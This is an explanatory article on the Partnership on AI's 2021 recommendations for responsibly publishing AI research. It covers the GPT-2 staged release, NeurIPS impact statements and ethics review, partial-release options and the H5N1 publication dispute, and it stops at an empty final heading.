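# The Partnership on AI's 2021 Recommendations for Responsible Publication of AI Research

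## Where the white paper came from and what it recommends

*Managing the Risks of AI Research* is a white paper on how to publish artificial intelligence research that others could misuse. The Partnership on AI (PAI), a non-profit coalition of companies, universities and civil society groups, released it on 6 May 2021 after two years of meetings with researchers. The paper makes six voluntary recommendations for individual researchers, people who direct research, and conferences and journals. PAI presented them as a first step that it expected to revise.

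AI researchers have long published almost all their work. They usually post new results online as free papers, often with the code and the trained model, so that others can check the work and build on it. PAI's founding tenets include a commitment to open research. But people can also use a model that writes fluent text to produce spam, or a video-editing method to fake footage. Biologists and computer security specialists already had procedures for such cases, while AI researchers, whose field had grown very quickly, had hardly any.

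### The GPT-2 release

Much of the debate behind the white paper started with GPT-2, a language model that the AI laboratory OpenAI announced on 14 February 2019 in *Better language models and their implications*. A language model is a program that can write text by repeatedly predicting the next word. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and OpenAI had trained it on 8 million web pages. Given a short prompt, it could write a page or more of fairly coherent text.

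OpenAI published a technical paper on GPT-2, some code for generating text and a much smaller version of the model. It held back the full model's parameters, the training data and the training code. It said it feared that people would use GPT-2 to write misleading news, impersonate others online, flood social media with abusive or fake posts, and automate spam and phishing. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and admitted it was "not sure that it is the right decision today". It knew that other groups could rebuild the model, but hoped that fewer would do so at first and that the field would have time to discuss the issue.

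The February announcement gave no timetable, but OpenAI promised to discuss the strategy again in six months. In May it introduced "staged release," in which weaker versions of a system come out first and stronger ones follow if no serious misuse appears. MIT Technology Review described this as a revision of the company's stance, which seems fair, although OpenAI later described all nine months as one staged release. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) gives the sequence: 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. (OpenAI's first posts gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million, so both sets of figures are in circulation.) Meanwhile, four research institutions studied the larger versions under partnerships with OpenAI.

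Machine learning researchers mostly disliked the decision. In reactions collected by the technology site Packt Hub, Anima Anandkumar called OpenAI's conduct the "opposite of open" and accused it of spreading fear while obstructing replication. Others proposed that the company rename itself "ClosedAI". Mark Riedl thought that withholding the model made it seem more important than it was and got OpenAI credit for saving the world.

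Hugh Zhang made a more developed case for release in The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019). He separated destructive technologies, such as nuclear weapons, from deceptive ones, such as photo editing. Societies have to restrict access to nuclear weapons because knowing about them protects nobody from fallout, whereas people who know about Photoshop trust pictures less readily, which helps protect them from doctored ones. By this argument, the best defence against machine-written text is to make it familiar. Zhang did accept a short delay before release, provided that OpenAI committed to a date. The Gradient also published the opposing view. *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* argued that the Photoshop comparison was less reassuring than it seemed, because fake media had never been so easy to make and people had never depended so heavily on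 social media for the truth.

Jeremy Howard, who had helped develop the techniques behind such models, considered whom the restriction would stop. In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), he estimated that training GPT-2 took about 80 graphics processors for a month, or roughly $50,000 of rented computing, and perhaps $100,000 with trial and error. A government running a disinformation campaign could easily pay that, but small organisations that wanted to study the model or build defences could not afford it. He also saw value in a warning period of at least a couple of months, and said he did not know whether OpenAI should release the model.

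Many people who worked on AI policy welcomed the attempt to develop publication norms even though they did not find GPT-2 especially risky, according to a commentator at CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. They disagreed with researchers partly because researchers were asking whether this model was dangerous enough to withhold, while policy people were asking whether the field should practise withholding work before it produced something that was. The law professor Rebecca Crootof took the policy view in *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms* (2019), and pointed out that several other developers of language models had already limited their own releases, some of them citing OpenAI. She also warned that a company might exaggerate a danger to excuse secrecy that served its own interests. She proposed that developers describe what a system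 can do and why they are withholding it, so that outsiders can judge their reasons.

### Replications and what OpenAI learned

By August 2019 OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Two student efforts show how differently such groups behaved.

Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter copy of GPT-2 and announced that he would publish it on 1 July. He had spent about 200 hours and 600 to 800 euros of his own, and Google gave him free computing, so Howard's figure of $100,000 did not stop him. Leahy invited people to talk him out of publishing. An hour with OpenAI staff did not change his mind, but a conversation with Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on AI safety, did. In *The Hacker Learns to Trust*, Leahy explained that his main concern went beyond GPT-2.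 He believed that someone would eventually build something truly dangerous, and that by then researchers should be used to respecting each other's safety concerns and not punishing delay. In an *Addendum*, he reported that his copy scored 43.79 on a standard test of predicting Wikipedia text, where lower is better and OpenAI's model scored 18.67. He doubted that his copy was as capable as even the smallest version OpenAI had released.

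Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues at Brown University did the opposite in *OpenGPT-2*. In August they put the parameters of their own 1.5-billion-parameter replica online so that others could build on them. After that, anybody could download a model much like the one OpenAI was still withholding. The restriction had therefore delayed public access to such a model by about six months, somewhat more than Howard's minimum. OpenAI kept to its schedule anyway, arguing that the field needed a test case of a complete staged release.

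OpenAI used the time to look for misuse. Staff monitored forums with a history of spreading disinformation and organising hate campaigns. They found people discussing how to misuse GPT-2 but no sign that anyone was writing the code. Those people showed little technical understanding, and their discussions had declined by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues attributed the discussions to the media attention that followed OpenAI's announcement.

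The partners' results were less reassuring. A centre on terrorism and extremism at the Middlebury Institute trained GPT-2 further on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist texts, and the resulting models wrote propaganda for each cause. Cornell researchers asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's output out of 10. The average was 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter version, 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version and 6.91 for the full model. The small increase between the last two made OpenAI more willing to release the full model. OpenAI's best detector recognised the full model's text about 95 percent of the time, but in August the company had estimated that a detector in real use would need at least 99.9 percent.

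In its November announcement, *GPT-2 1.5B release*, OpenAI said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". This is decent evidence about amateurs but much weaker evidence about anybody else, because governments and organised criminals do not plan on public forums. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that they could not rule out work by either group.

They also wrote that OpenAI had not known before the February announcement whether other laboratories were close to a similar model, and that afterwards it could rarely find out how far attempts to replicate its model had got. How much a delay achieves depends on what others publish, and there was no channel for asking them.

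### From a dinner to a white paper

PAI took up the matter within weeks, hosting a dinner with OpenAI in early March 2019. *When Is It Appropriate to Publish High-Stakes AI Research?*, by Leibowicz, Adler and Eckersley, describes the event. The guests, in groups, acted as the review panel of an imaginary technology company. Each group had to decide whether to publish an invented breakthrough, including its paper, code, training data and trained model. The breakthroughs were in generating video, finding software vulnerabilities automatically, and conversation and reading comprehension.

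Participants who played the panel saw that a company that declines to publish probably gains a few months or years before another laboratory gets the same result. They therefore found it more useful to ask what defenders could do during a delay than whether to suppress a result permanently. News of the result might also leak and force an early decision. Many of them thought it easier to change a risky project at the design stage than to finish it and then struggle over whether to release it. This idea reappears in the white paper's third recommendation.

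A short survey of 20 AI researchers followed. One group thought openness remains the best norm in almost all cases, another thought review before publication might be useful, and a third thought researchers should share risky work within trusted circles. The respondents agreed that if the field was going to restrict openness at all, its organisations should use common standards rather than each invent their own. PAI called the sample unscientific, and 20 people are too few to represent the field. The agreement was also conditional, so even someone who opposed every restriction could share it.

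The case for common standards is independent of the survey. PAI's project page, *Publication Norms for Responsible AI*, lists ways careful behaviour could backfire when only some people practise it. A laboratory might delay a release to work on safeguards, and a competitor might use the delay to launch a similar system without any. A team might withhold its training data for good reasons, and a conference might reject the paper because its rules require public data. The list also includes Crootof's worry that a company might protect its intellectual property under the guise of social responsibility.

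OpenAI began working with PAI on the project in June 2019. On 13 and 20 May 2020, PAI held two workshops with the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, a non-profit research group, which published its own conclusions in *Publication Norms for Responsible AI* (2020). Several resemble recommendations in the later white paper, including wider peer review and statements of societal impact at every conference. The institute also sketched a scoring system. Each reviewer would rate the likelihood of each risk from 0 to 5, multiply it by a weight for the severity of the harm, and add up the results. If the reviewers' average total passed a threshold, the venue could reject the paper, send it to outside experts or attach conditions. The white paper recommends no such formula and leaves the sorting of research by risk level to future work.

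The Montreal report also considered the objections that strict rules might drive risky work into a "black market" beyond the reach of criticism and shut out newcomers from countries with little presence at the main conferences. The institute thought the first risk was small because AI researchers' careers depend on recognised venues. PAI relied on the same fact when it chose conferences and journals as a place to intervene.

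The last large consultation was a workshop on the broader impacts of AI research in December 2020 at NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences. NeurIPS had begun that year to require authors to write about the societal effects of their work.

Rosie Campbell of PAI led the project and the writing. The acknowledgments credit nine outside contributors, including Grace Abuhamad of the software company ServiceNow, Joseph Lindley of Lancaster University, Aviv Ovadya of the Thoughtful Technology Project and Liesbeth Venema of the journal *Nature Machine Intelligence*. Lancaster's repository lists *Managing the Risks of AI Research* under Lindley and Campbell (2021). Commenters included staff of OpenAI, DeepMind, Microsoft and Facebook, but PAI states that the paper does not represent the views of any particular member.

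### The six recommendations

Individual researchers should:

1. Report more in their papers, namely what the work contributes and why they did it, what its downstream consequences might be, and how much computing it used.
2. Make discussion of downstream consequences a normal part of research life.

Research leadership, meaning principal investigators, managers and laboratory heads, should:

3. Review possible downstream consequences early in a project, well before publication.
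4. Commend researchers who point out negative consequences.

Conferences and journals should:

5. Have peer reviewers assess how well authors have engaged with downstream consequences.
6. Set up a separate review process, with experts from several disciplines, for papers that may carry serious risks.

PAI mostly recommended that people say more about their work. A venue would consider holding something back only under the sixth recommendation, and PAI wanted that to be rare. PAI considered publishing widely the responsible choice for most research, because doing so spreads the benefits and lets others find and study the harms.

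### Scope and terms

The white paper focuses on publication, which PAI defined broadly because AI results often appear as preprints, blog posts or open-source code without peer review. PAI mostly left out how researchers choose and fund projects and how companies turn results into products, though it acknowledged that in AI there is often no clear line between publishing research and deploying a product. The recommendations are addressed to researchers, their managers and publishing venues, partly for the practical reason that these groups are closest to peer review and had attended PAI's meetings. None are addressed specifically to funders or lawmakers.

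PAI had noticed in those meetings that people used "responsible research" to mean several different things, so it separated them. Research integrity is honesty and rigour in establishing a finding. Research ethics is treating the people involved decently during the work. Research culture is the working environment, including the pressure to publish and the freedom to disagree. Downstream consequences are the effects on society once someone applies the research, including indirect effects.

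Suppose a laboratory develops a more accurate facial recognition method. Whether it reports the error rates honestly is a matter of integrity, and whether the people in the training photographs consented is a matter of ethics. If a junior member has doubts but keeps quiet because a conference deadline is near, the problem is one of culture. If a police force later uses the method to track a minority, that is a downstream consequence, which could follow even if the laboratory had done everything else right. The white paper is mainly about downstream consequences. PAI admitted that the categories overlap, since a team that has to rush will have less time to think about misuse.

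### Do researchers answer for what others do?

All six recommendations assume that researchers share responsibility for what their work makes possible. In PAI's consultations, some researchers disagreed, considering the uses of their work outside their remit and believing they should focus only on scientific progress. On this view, scientists are responsible for sound methods and truthful reporting, and whoever applies the results is responsible for how they are used.

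PAI gave several reasons for disagreeing. Researchers are members of society, and hardly anyone else knows as much about what their methods can do. Governments and companies pay for AI research because they expect it to have effects. Biosecurity researchers already accept some responsibility of this kind, and many professions have ethical codes. The comparison with other fields is the weakest reason, because it shows only that scientists can live with such a duty, not that they have one. The point about funding is harder to dismiss, since someone who promises benefits in a grant application cannot easily declare the harms irrelevant, though it is weaker for very abstract work.

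The appeal to expertise depends on how well researchers can foresee the effects of their work. They know the technique, but few have training in risk assessment or social science, and PAI accepted that predicting indirect effects takes people from many disciplines. It therefore described the responsibility as shared with regulators, companies and publishers.

The GPT-2 decision suggests that even a team that thinks hard about misuse may foresee the risks but misjudge their timing. Jack Clark, who worked at OpenAI at the time, revisited the decision in a 2024 essay quoted in *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024). He compared forecasting AI risks to financial trading, where a person can be right about what will happen and still be unlikely to get the timing right. Willison noted that by then, training a GPT-2-class model from scratch cost around $20.

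## Asking researchers to foresee and report harm

Recommendations 1, 2 and 5, on reporting, discussion and peer review, are about how researchers describe the possible effects of their own work. NeurIPS had already required something similar of authors in 2020, so there is fairly good evidence on how researchers respond to such requirements.

### What authors should report

The Partnership on AI asked authors to add three kinds of information to their papers, even when no conference or journal requires it and even when they publish only a preprint.

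The first is what the work contributes and why the researchers did it. Readers often cannot tell whether a paper offers a slightly better score on an existing test or a new technique. For sensitive research, researchers should also name the legitimate uses, so that others can weigh them against the risks. PAI's example is video manipulation, which film studios use for digital effects and others use to make fake videos of people without their consent. Researchers publishing such work should mention both uses and point to defences, such as software that detects altered images.

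PAI also asked researchers to discuss the downstream consequences of their work. Many had told PAI they felt unqualified to do this. PAI replied that it did not expect a complete forecast. It compared foresight to a muscle that grows stronger with exercise, though it was expressing a hope more than reporting a finding.

The last item is the amount of computing power used. Reporting it helps others reproduce the result and estimate its environmental impact. It also indicates how much someone else would have to spend to build a similar system, and therefore which malicious actors could afford to.

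### How much reflection a paper needs

PAI proposed that the amount of original reflection in a paper be proportional to the paper's contribution, because readers would learn little if every facial recognition paper included the same paragraph about surveillance. Under this rule of thumb, authors would focus on the capability their own work adds and cite earlier discussions for the rest. For an incremental advance, a short statement with a citation may be enough.

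In this example with invented numbers, a team publishes a face-swapping method. In the first case, the method is slightly more accurate than the previous best and costs the same to train. In the second, it is no more accurate but far cheaper to train. Training costs are based on an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, which is one graphics processor running for one hour.

| | Small accuracy gain | Cheaper training |
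|---|---|---|
| Training | 20,000 GPU-hours | 300 GPU-hours |
| Cost at $2 per GPU-hour | $40,000 | $600 |
| Time on eight processors | About 104 days | About a day and a half |

In the first version, the main risks are ones that earlier papers have described, such as harassment and faked evidence. The team can cite a good discussion of them and add a sentence or two on whether the extra accuracy makes fakes harder to spot. In the second version, training costs $600 instead of $40,000, so one person with a grudge could now afford to build the system, not only a company or a government. The team should therefore write at some length about who might now train such a system and what could be done to stop them. Readers need the number of GPU-hours to calculate the change in cost.

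The calculation covers only a single successful training run and assumes that the attacker has the data and the skill. It matters most when the team keeps the trained model private. If the team puts the model online, an attacker doesn't need to train one and pays only to run it.

A small advance can also do a lot of harm. PAI acknowledged in a footnote that a small improvement to a technology with known harmful uses might push it past a tipping point, after which many people adopt it. It left such cases to the separate risk review in its sixth recommendation, because a paper's authors would probably only repeat familiar harms. This is reasonable, but the review works only if somebody notices the paper.

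PAI also admitted that the rule gives authors a reason to understate their contribution, and it offered no specific remedy. Publishing incentives probably discourage this, because reviewers look for novelty and significance, and an author who plays down the work to avoid writing a few paragraphs risks rejection. It is easier for an author to claim that the technical contribution is large but its social impact is negligible.

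### Talking about consequences and reviewing the discussion

PAI intended the second recommendation to make these conversations a normal part of research well before anyone writes a paper. It suggested that researchers hold seminars on the possible consequences of their projects, ask their supervisors and peers what applications they foresee, and work with people from other disciplines. It also suggested design fiction, in which people invent future products or scenarios to think through a technology's effects.

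Timing is the main reason for this recommendation. Bernstein, Levi and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Society Review of Artificial Intelligence Research*, argued that conference requirements come too late, because by then researchers have settled on their data, models and evaluation methods. Their programme at Stanford University instead asks researchers applying for funding to identify risks to society and explain how the project's design will reduce them.

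Some researchers worried that public discussion of misuse would give malicious people ideas. PAI accepted that this could happen and suggested that authors show the full discussion to reviewers but remove the sensitive parts before publication.

Under the fifth recommendation, reviewers assess the breadth, depth and relevance of the authors' discussion of possible harms, much as they assess whether authors have dealt properly with earlier literature. They do not decide whether the work is too harmful to publish. PAI separated the two judgements because authors would hide serious risks if admitting them could get a paper rejected. A dangerous paper with a frank and thorough discussion should therefore do better on this criterion than a fairly harmless paper with a careless one. PAI let each venue choose whether to require a separate statement, ask for supplementary material or accept a discussion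 spread through the paper.

### What authors wrote for NeurIPS in 2020

In 2020, NeurIPS required papers to include a broader impact statement, which did not count towards the page limit, and asked authors to cover both good and bad effects. The official guidance was short and somewhat contradictory. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) points out that NeurIPS told authors on one page that no paper would be rejected solely because of its statement, but warned on another that papers could be rejected on ethical grounds.

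Abuhamad and Rheault (2020), in *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time*, surveyed 50 researchers recruited through email lists, Slack channels and social media, so the sample is small and self-selected. Of the 74 percent who had submitted a paper, most spent less than two hours on the broader impact statement, and about 84 percent wrote it without help from anyone but their co-authors. More than 75 percent believed that the statements had no effect on reviewers' decisions. Some respondents valued the chance to reflect, while others called the requirement a burden, and one compared it to writing fiction.

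These answers bear on two objections that PAI discussed. The first is that the work takes time away from research. The survey results suggest that each paper needs only a modest amount of time, although two hours for each of more than 9,000 submissions would total some 18,000 hours. The second is that authors will treat the task as box-ticking. The survey is more worrying on this point, since one respondent expected people to copy from previous years' statements. PAI thought that guidance and worked examples would help, and 92 percent of respondents said that examples would have helped them most, although lazy authors would copy from those too.

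Three groups of researchers then studied the statements. In *Overcoming Failures of Imagination in AI Infused System Development and Deployment* (2020), Boyarskaya, Olteanu and Crawford read 35 papers already online as preprints and reported themes but no counts. Some authors treated a technical improvement as a social benefit in itself, or counted only benefits to companies and governments. Others left all responsibility for misuse to users. Boyarskaya and colleagues also found better habits, such as admitting uncertainty and considering several groups of people. One paper mentioned that its method could hurt people paid to label data online.

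Nanayakkara and colleagues put all the accepted papers in random order and coded their statements by theme, stopping after 300 because new ones added little. The most common theme was efficiency (30 percent of statements), followed by bias and fairness (24 percent), robustness and reliability (21 percent) and privacy (19 percent). Only 6 percent discussed effects on the media, such as misinformation, even though GPT-2 had made machine-written fake news a public issue the year before. Many authors presented efficiency as good without saying who would benefit. Still, 64 percent of statements mentioned somebody the work might affect.

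The largest study, *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021), covered every accepted paper. It collected all 1,898 statements, which averaged 169 words, or about seven sentences. It counted 10 percent as opting out, for example by writing only "Not applicable". The rate was 25 percent for papers on theory and 1 percent for papers on the social aspects of machine learning. NeurIPS had explicitly allowed theorists to opt out, but three quarters of the theory papers did not. The longest statement, at 4,337 words, was in OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, and discussed misuse, fairness and energy use in detail. Such a long discussion of a major advance is consistent with PAI's rule, but nothing had obliged OpenAI to write it.

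Ashurst and colleagues also found that the average statement contained 4.6 synonyms of "positive" and 3.6 of "negative". This measure is crude, as they acknowledged, because an author can describe a benefit or a danger without using any of those words. But Nanayakkara and colleagues, who read the statements closely, also found authors who mentioned only benefits or added a brief caveat about harm at the end.

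PAI's main answer to the objection that authors will hide risks was that venues should not decide whether a paper is too dangerous solely from the risks its authors list. NeurIPS had roughly followed that principle in 2020, and most surveyed authors thought nobody was using the statements at all, yet authors still emphasized positive impacts. Fear of rejection is therefore unlikely to fully explain this emphasis. Ashurst and colleagues suggested that some authors had confused the statement with the "broader impacts" sections of grant applications, which reward optimism, and that nobody had given authors much reason to think harder.

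PAI also worried that authors and reviewers might wrongly believe they had covered every risk and stop looking. Boyarskaya and colleagues found some of this overconfidence. In one paper, the authors wrote that a failure of their method might confuse engineers but would have no negative ethical or societal consequences. PAI recommended repeated reflection as a project develops, which the 2020 authors mostly did not do. Nanayakkara and colleagues concluded from the retrospective wording that authors had probably written their statements near the end of the research, partly because NeurIPS announced the requirement when many projects were already well advanced.

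### From a required statement to a checklist

In March 2021, shortly before PAI published its white paper, NeurIPS replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist. In one item, it asked authors whether they had discussed potential negative societal impacts. The discussion could appear anywhere in the paper but now counted towards the page limit, which NeurIPS raised by one page to make room for it and other new requirements.

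For *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews*, Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues wrote a program that searched the accepted papers for phrases such as "societal impact". It found discussions in 768 papers, or 32.9 percent. The year before, about 90 percent had contained a real attempt at such a discussion. The program could have missed discussions that used other words, but the researchers read a dozen of the papers it had passed over and found none.

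The median statement in the main body of a paper fell from 136 words in 2020 to 113, even though authors who still wrote statements might have been expected to be the keen ones and to write more. The change seems to have reduced the number of statements without improving those that remained, which is discouraging for PAI's request that authors report consequences voluntarily.

Liu and colleagues then coded a random sample of 231 statements. Although NeurIPS had asked about negative impacts, 36 percent of the statements discussed positive ones. Only 11 percent proposed a way to reduce a harm, and the authors had carried one out in just five papers. Many authors left the problem to practitioners or to future research.

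Other researchers argued that their paper shared the risks of its subfield and added none. In one paper on clustering, which means sorting data into groups, the researchers wrote that such methods can raise problems of fairness and privacy but said they expected no new harm "beyond what is already known". Liu and colleagues saw this as a way to pass on responsibility. PAI's proportionality rule allows something quite close to it, but PAI wanted authors to cite a thorough discussion of the shared risks. A reviewer who applies the rule therefore has to check that the discussion exists and that the paper adds no further risk.

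### How well reviewers could judge

NeurIPS also introduced ethics review in 2020. Ordinary reviewers could flag a paper for specialists to examine its ethical problems. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues, 2021) reports that ethics advisers received 13 papers with strong technical reviews. The conference rejected four and accepted seven on condition that the authors revised their impact statements or removed problematic data.

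The 2021 process was much larger. *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021) reported that reviewers flagged 265 of 9,122 submissions (2.9 percent) to 105 ethics reviewers. The organisers called the process "educational, not prohibitive", and the results fit. They conditionally accepted eight papers, all of which were eventually accepted, and rejected one on ethical grounds because its authors could not have made the necessary changes in time.

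The flags were unreliable. NeurIPS had two independent committees review the same 882 papers to test how consistent its reviewing was. One committee flagged 23 and the other 22, but only three papers were on both lists. That is more than chance would produce (fewer than one paper), but too little agreement to rely on. Reviewers also missed papers on generating faces and voices, which the organisers found late in the process by searching for keywords. The team in the face-swapping example could therefore have escaped ethics review.

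For about a quarter of the papers with two ethics reviews, even the specialist reviewers disagreed on whether there was any ethical issue. For about 35 percent, one reviewer thought the authors had failed to acknowledge the issue and the other thought they had acknowledged it adequately. (Both figures are derived from percentages given by Bengio and colleagues.) Under the fifth recommendation, ordinary reviewers, who have less training in such judgements, would answer a question very close to the second one. PAI expected judgements to become more consistent as norms developed, and noted that peer review works even though reviewers often disagree about scientific merit. That reply is fair as long as the discussion of consequences remains one criterion among several.

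The ethics reviewers found the checklist's pointers insufficient and often had to read whole papers in a short time. Bengio and colleagues noted that a designated section for authors' discussion of harms makes the reviewers' job easier. PAI had left open whether to use a separate section, but it seems the better default because reviewers' time is scarce.

Liu and colleagues analysed all 96 publicly available ethics reviews, which covered 50 papers, and found that two thirds recommended adding material, while 6 percent recommended removing some. When authors replied, they always agreed to at least some of the suggestions. However, the reviews of 215 rejected papers were not public, and authors whose papers were accepted had good reason to be agreeable.

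Much of this work also concerned research ethics and integrity rather than downstream consequences. Only 52 of the flags in 2021 concerned harmful applications and impacts, while others concerned plagiarism, privacy or missing documentation. NAACL, a language technology conference, accepted seven papers conditionally in 2021, and its *Program Chairs Comments on Ethics Review Process* shows that most of the conditions involved clarifying how authors had handled research on human subjects. The number of papers that a conference sends to ethics review is therefore a poor indication of how many could enable misuse. At NeurIPS, that number rose to 474 in 2022 and 502 in 2023, but fell as a share of submissions from 4.37 to 3.77 percent between those years, according to NeurIPS (2023).

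### Uptake of the white paper

The NeurIPS statement and checklist both came before the white paper, and PAI cited them as precedents. The white paper's clearest influence was on the journal *Nature Machine Intelligence*. On 19 May 2021, thirteen days after PAI published, the journal ran an editorial called *How to be responsible in AI publication*, which described the white paper as timely advice. Srikumar, Finlay and colleagues report in *Advancing ethics review practices in AI research* (2022) that the editorial also announced that some submissions would need an ethical statement.

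The journal's rule is narrower than PAI's recommendation. It applies to research that involves identifying or detecting people or groups, including work with behavioural and socio-economic data. The requirement therefore depends on a paper's subject, whereas PAI put most weight on the size of the contribution. Editors can apply a rule about subjects more easily, but this one would normally not cover a text generator such as GPT-2. Liesbeth Venema, who worked at the journal, had contributed to PAI's white paper, so the journal was not an outsider persuaded by PAI.

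Srikumar and colleagues list several practices that other venues had adopted by the end of 2022 and that resemble the recommendations, though they don't attribute them to PAI. ICLR, another large machine learning conference, required authors to acknowledge a code of ethics but expected them to discuss ethics only when necessary. ACL Rolling Review, which handles papers for language technology conferences, used a checklist on responsible research. *Atomist or Holist* (2022) reports that CVPR, a computer vision conference, "strongly encourages" authors to discuss consequences. Most conferences and journals had no ethics review.

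PAI continued to work with organisers, and in February 2022 it held a workshop with the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, and CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation. The resulting report, *A Culture of Ethical AI* (2022), offers conferences several options. Participants thought that checklists get researchers thinking but can also narrow what they think about, so they recommended combining checklists with open-ended statements. They also proposed practical training for authors and reviewers, awards for papers with excellent ethical reflection, a larger role for people affected by AI systems, and rolling deadlines to give authors more time to revise. The awards and deadlines deal with incentives, which the 2020 requirement had hardly addressed.

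In December 2022, Srikumar and colleagues from inside and outside PAI, including Abuhamad and Ashurst, published the comment in *Nature Machine Intelligence* that lists these practices. They called for more experiments with ethics review, more research on its effects and regular meetings where organisers could compare results. They acknowledged that existing studies could not show whether writing a statement had changed anyone's research. They suggested that venues might begin with voluntary review, so that authors could get used to it and would have less reason to game the process. Voluntary review may be the easiest way to start, but about two thirds of NeurIPS papers went without a statement when the conference stopped requiring them.

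## Deciding when to hold research back

Reviewers who follow the fifth recommendation judge how well authors discuss harm. In its sixth recommendation, the Partnership on AI (PAI) asked conferences and journals to have a separate group judge the harm itself. PAI wanted experts from several disciplines in this group because ordinary reviewers assess merit and rigour, and working out how people might misuse a result, and how to prevent that, takes other skills.

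The reviewers would mainly consider papers that are good enough to accept but have been flagged as a serious risk, and they would look for ways to publish the work in some form before refusing it. PAI's examples were removing the passages most useful to an attacker, releasing a system in stages, and giving the code only to vetted people. PAI thought this could matter most for papers that demonstrate an attack, because their authors need to warn people of a weakness without supplying the means to exploit it.

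The experts would not rely only on the risks that authors list, since authors who fear rejection may leave some out. PAI also worried that a company might write at length about minor problems to distract from risks in its main business.

PAI wanted restrictions to be rare, partly because reviewers might misjudge harmless work or discourage basic research, which often proves valuable later even when it has no obvious use at first. Suitable reviewers are also scarce. PAI proposed a shared database of experts but noted that some would have no employer to pay for their time.

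### Ways to release less

On its project page, the Partnership on AI listed many options between full publication and silence.

| What researchers can vary | Options |
|---|---|
| Timing | Wait until safeguards are ready; release weaker versions first; announce a date in advance; wait for an event, such as another group nearing the same result; reconsider at set intervals |
| Audience | Trusted collaborators and experts; anyone who applies and passes a check; selected journalists |
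| Components | A less detailed paper; a small sample of the data; a smaller model; code that runs on one processor but not on hundreds; an online service with usage limits |
| Licence | Use for stated purposes only; no passing on to others; consultation with the original team before any wider release |

Ovadya and Whittlestone (2019) had listed similar options in *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research*, which PAI cited. They also suggested assigning people safety levels, so that someone who passed an audit for a given level could see all material at that level without applying each time.

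Which component to withhold depends on whom the researchers are worried about. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) argued in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* that publication most helps people in a "Goldilocks zone", who can use a result but could not discover it. A new idea is most useful to strong teams that had nearly reached it themselves. Code is most useful to people with less skill, and a trained model to people who cannot afford the training. A laboratory that publishes its method but withholds the model therefore hinders amateurs much more than governments.

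Every way of holding research back has drawbacks. Other researchers find it harder to check work that is only partly published, vetting applicants is laborious, and malicious users will ignore a licence. Researchers who delay publication may also lose credit for a discovery. PAI suggested that they publish a cryptographic hash of the paper, a short code that anyone can later check against the full text to confirm that the paper existed when the hash was published.

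### The bird flu papers

Biologists had considered partial release in 2011 but could not make it work. H5N1 is a bird flu virus that rarely infects people and hardly ever spreads between them, but had killed about 60 percent of those known to have caught it. Two teams with US government funding, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, modified the virus so that it spread between ferrets through the air. They wanted to find out whether H5N1 could cause a human pandemic and which mutations to watch for. Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*.

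White House security staff saw the manuscripts and raised concerns, so the US health department consulted the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity. The government had created the board after the 2001 anthrax attacks to advise on dual-use research, meaning legitimate research that others could misuse to cause serious harm. In its first such review, in 2005, the board had unanimously supported publishing work that recreated the 1918 flu virus.

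The official statements in the National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013) show how the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity changed its position. On 20 December 2011 the board advised journals to publish the general conclusions of the H5N1 studies but leave out details that would let somebody repeat the experiments. Its members were unanimous and called the recommendation unprecedented in the life sciences, though it was not binding. The government said it was working on a secure way to give the details to researchers with a legitimate need.

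According to Tu's *Between Publishing and Perishing?*, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 39 other flu researchers agreed on 20 January 2012 to pause such work for 60 days. In February, a group convened by the World Health Organization extended the pause and urged the journals to publish everything.

The board met again on 29 and 30 March to consider revised manuscripts, new epidemiological data and security information. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full. It also voted 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some scientific clarifications. According to the National Academies, the six who voted against believed that Fouchier's data would help people misuse the research in the near term. They also doubted that health officials would benefit soon, because natural strains might mutate differently and existing surveillance could not detect a dangerous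 strain before it spread.

The US government accepted the majority's advice on 20 April. Dutch officials had told Fouchier that he needed an export licence to publish and could face up to six years in prison if he published without one. He first said he would ignore them, then applied for the licence and received it. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May, and *Science* later published Fouchier's.

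Redaction depended on a way to share the missing details only with legitimate scientists. No such system existed, and Tu reports that the editors of both journals did not know how to do it. Since 1985, US policy had provided only for open publication or formal classification. Many scientists outside the two laboratories already knew the methods, and one critic of the research called controls at the publication stage "utterly futile". Vetting might not have stopped an insider either. The FBI identified the anthrax attacker as Bruce Ivins, who had spent decades studying anthrax in government laboratories.

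Susan Ehrlich, a retired judge on the board, voted with the minority and argued in *H5N1* (2014) that officials should have spotted the danger long before the teams were ready to publish. The board's secrecy also led to leaks and to false rumours that members could not correct because they had sworn confidentiality. In March 2012 the government moved some scrutiny earlier, with a new policy on screening proposals for federally funded work on 15 high-risk pathogens and toxins.

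### An advisory board and risk levels for AI

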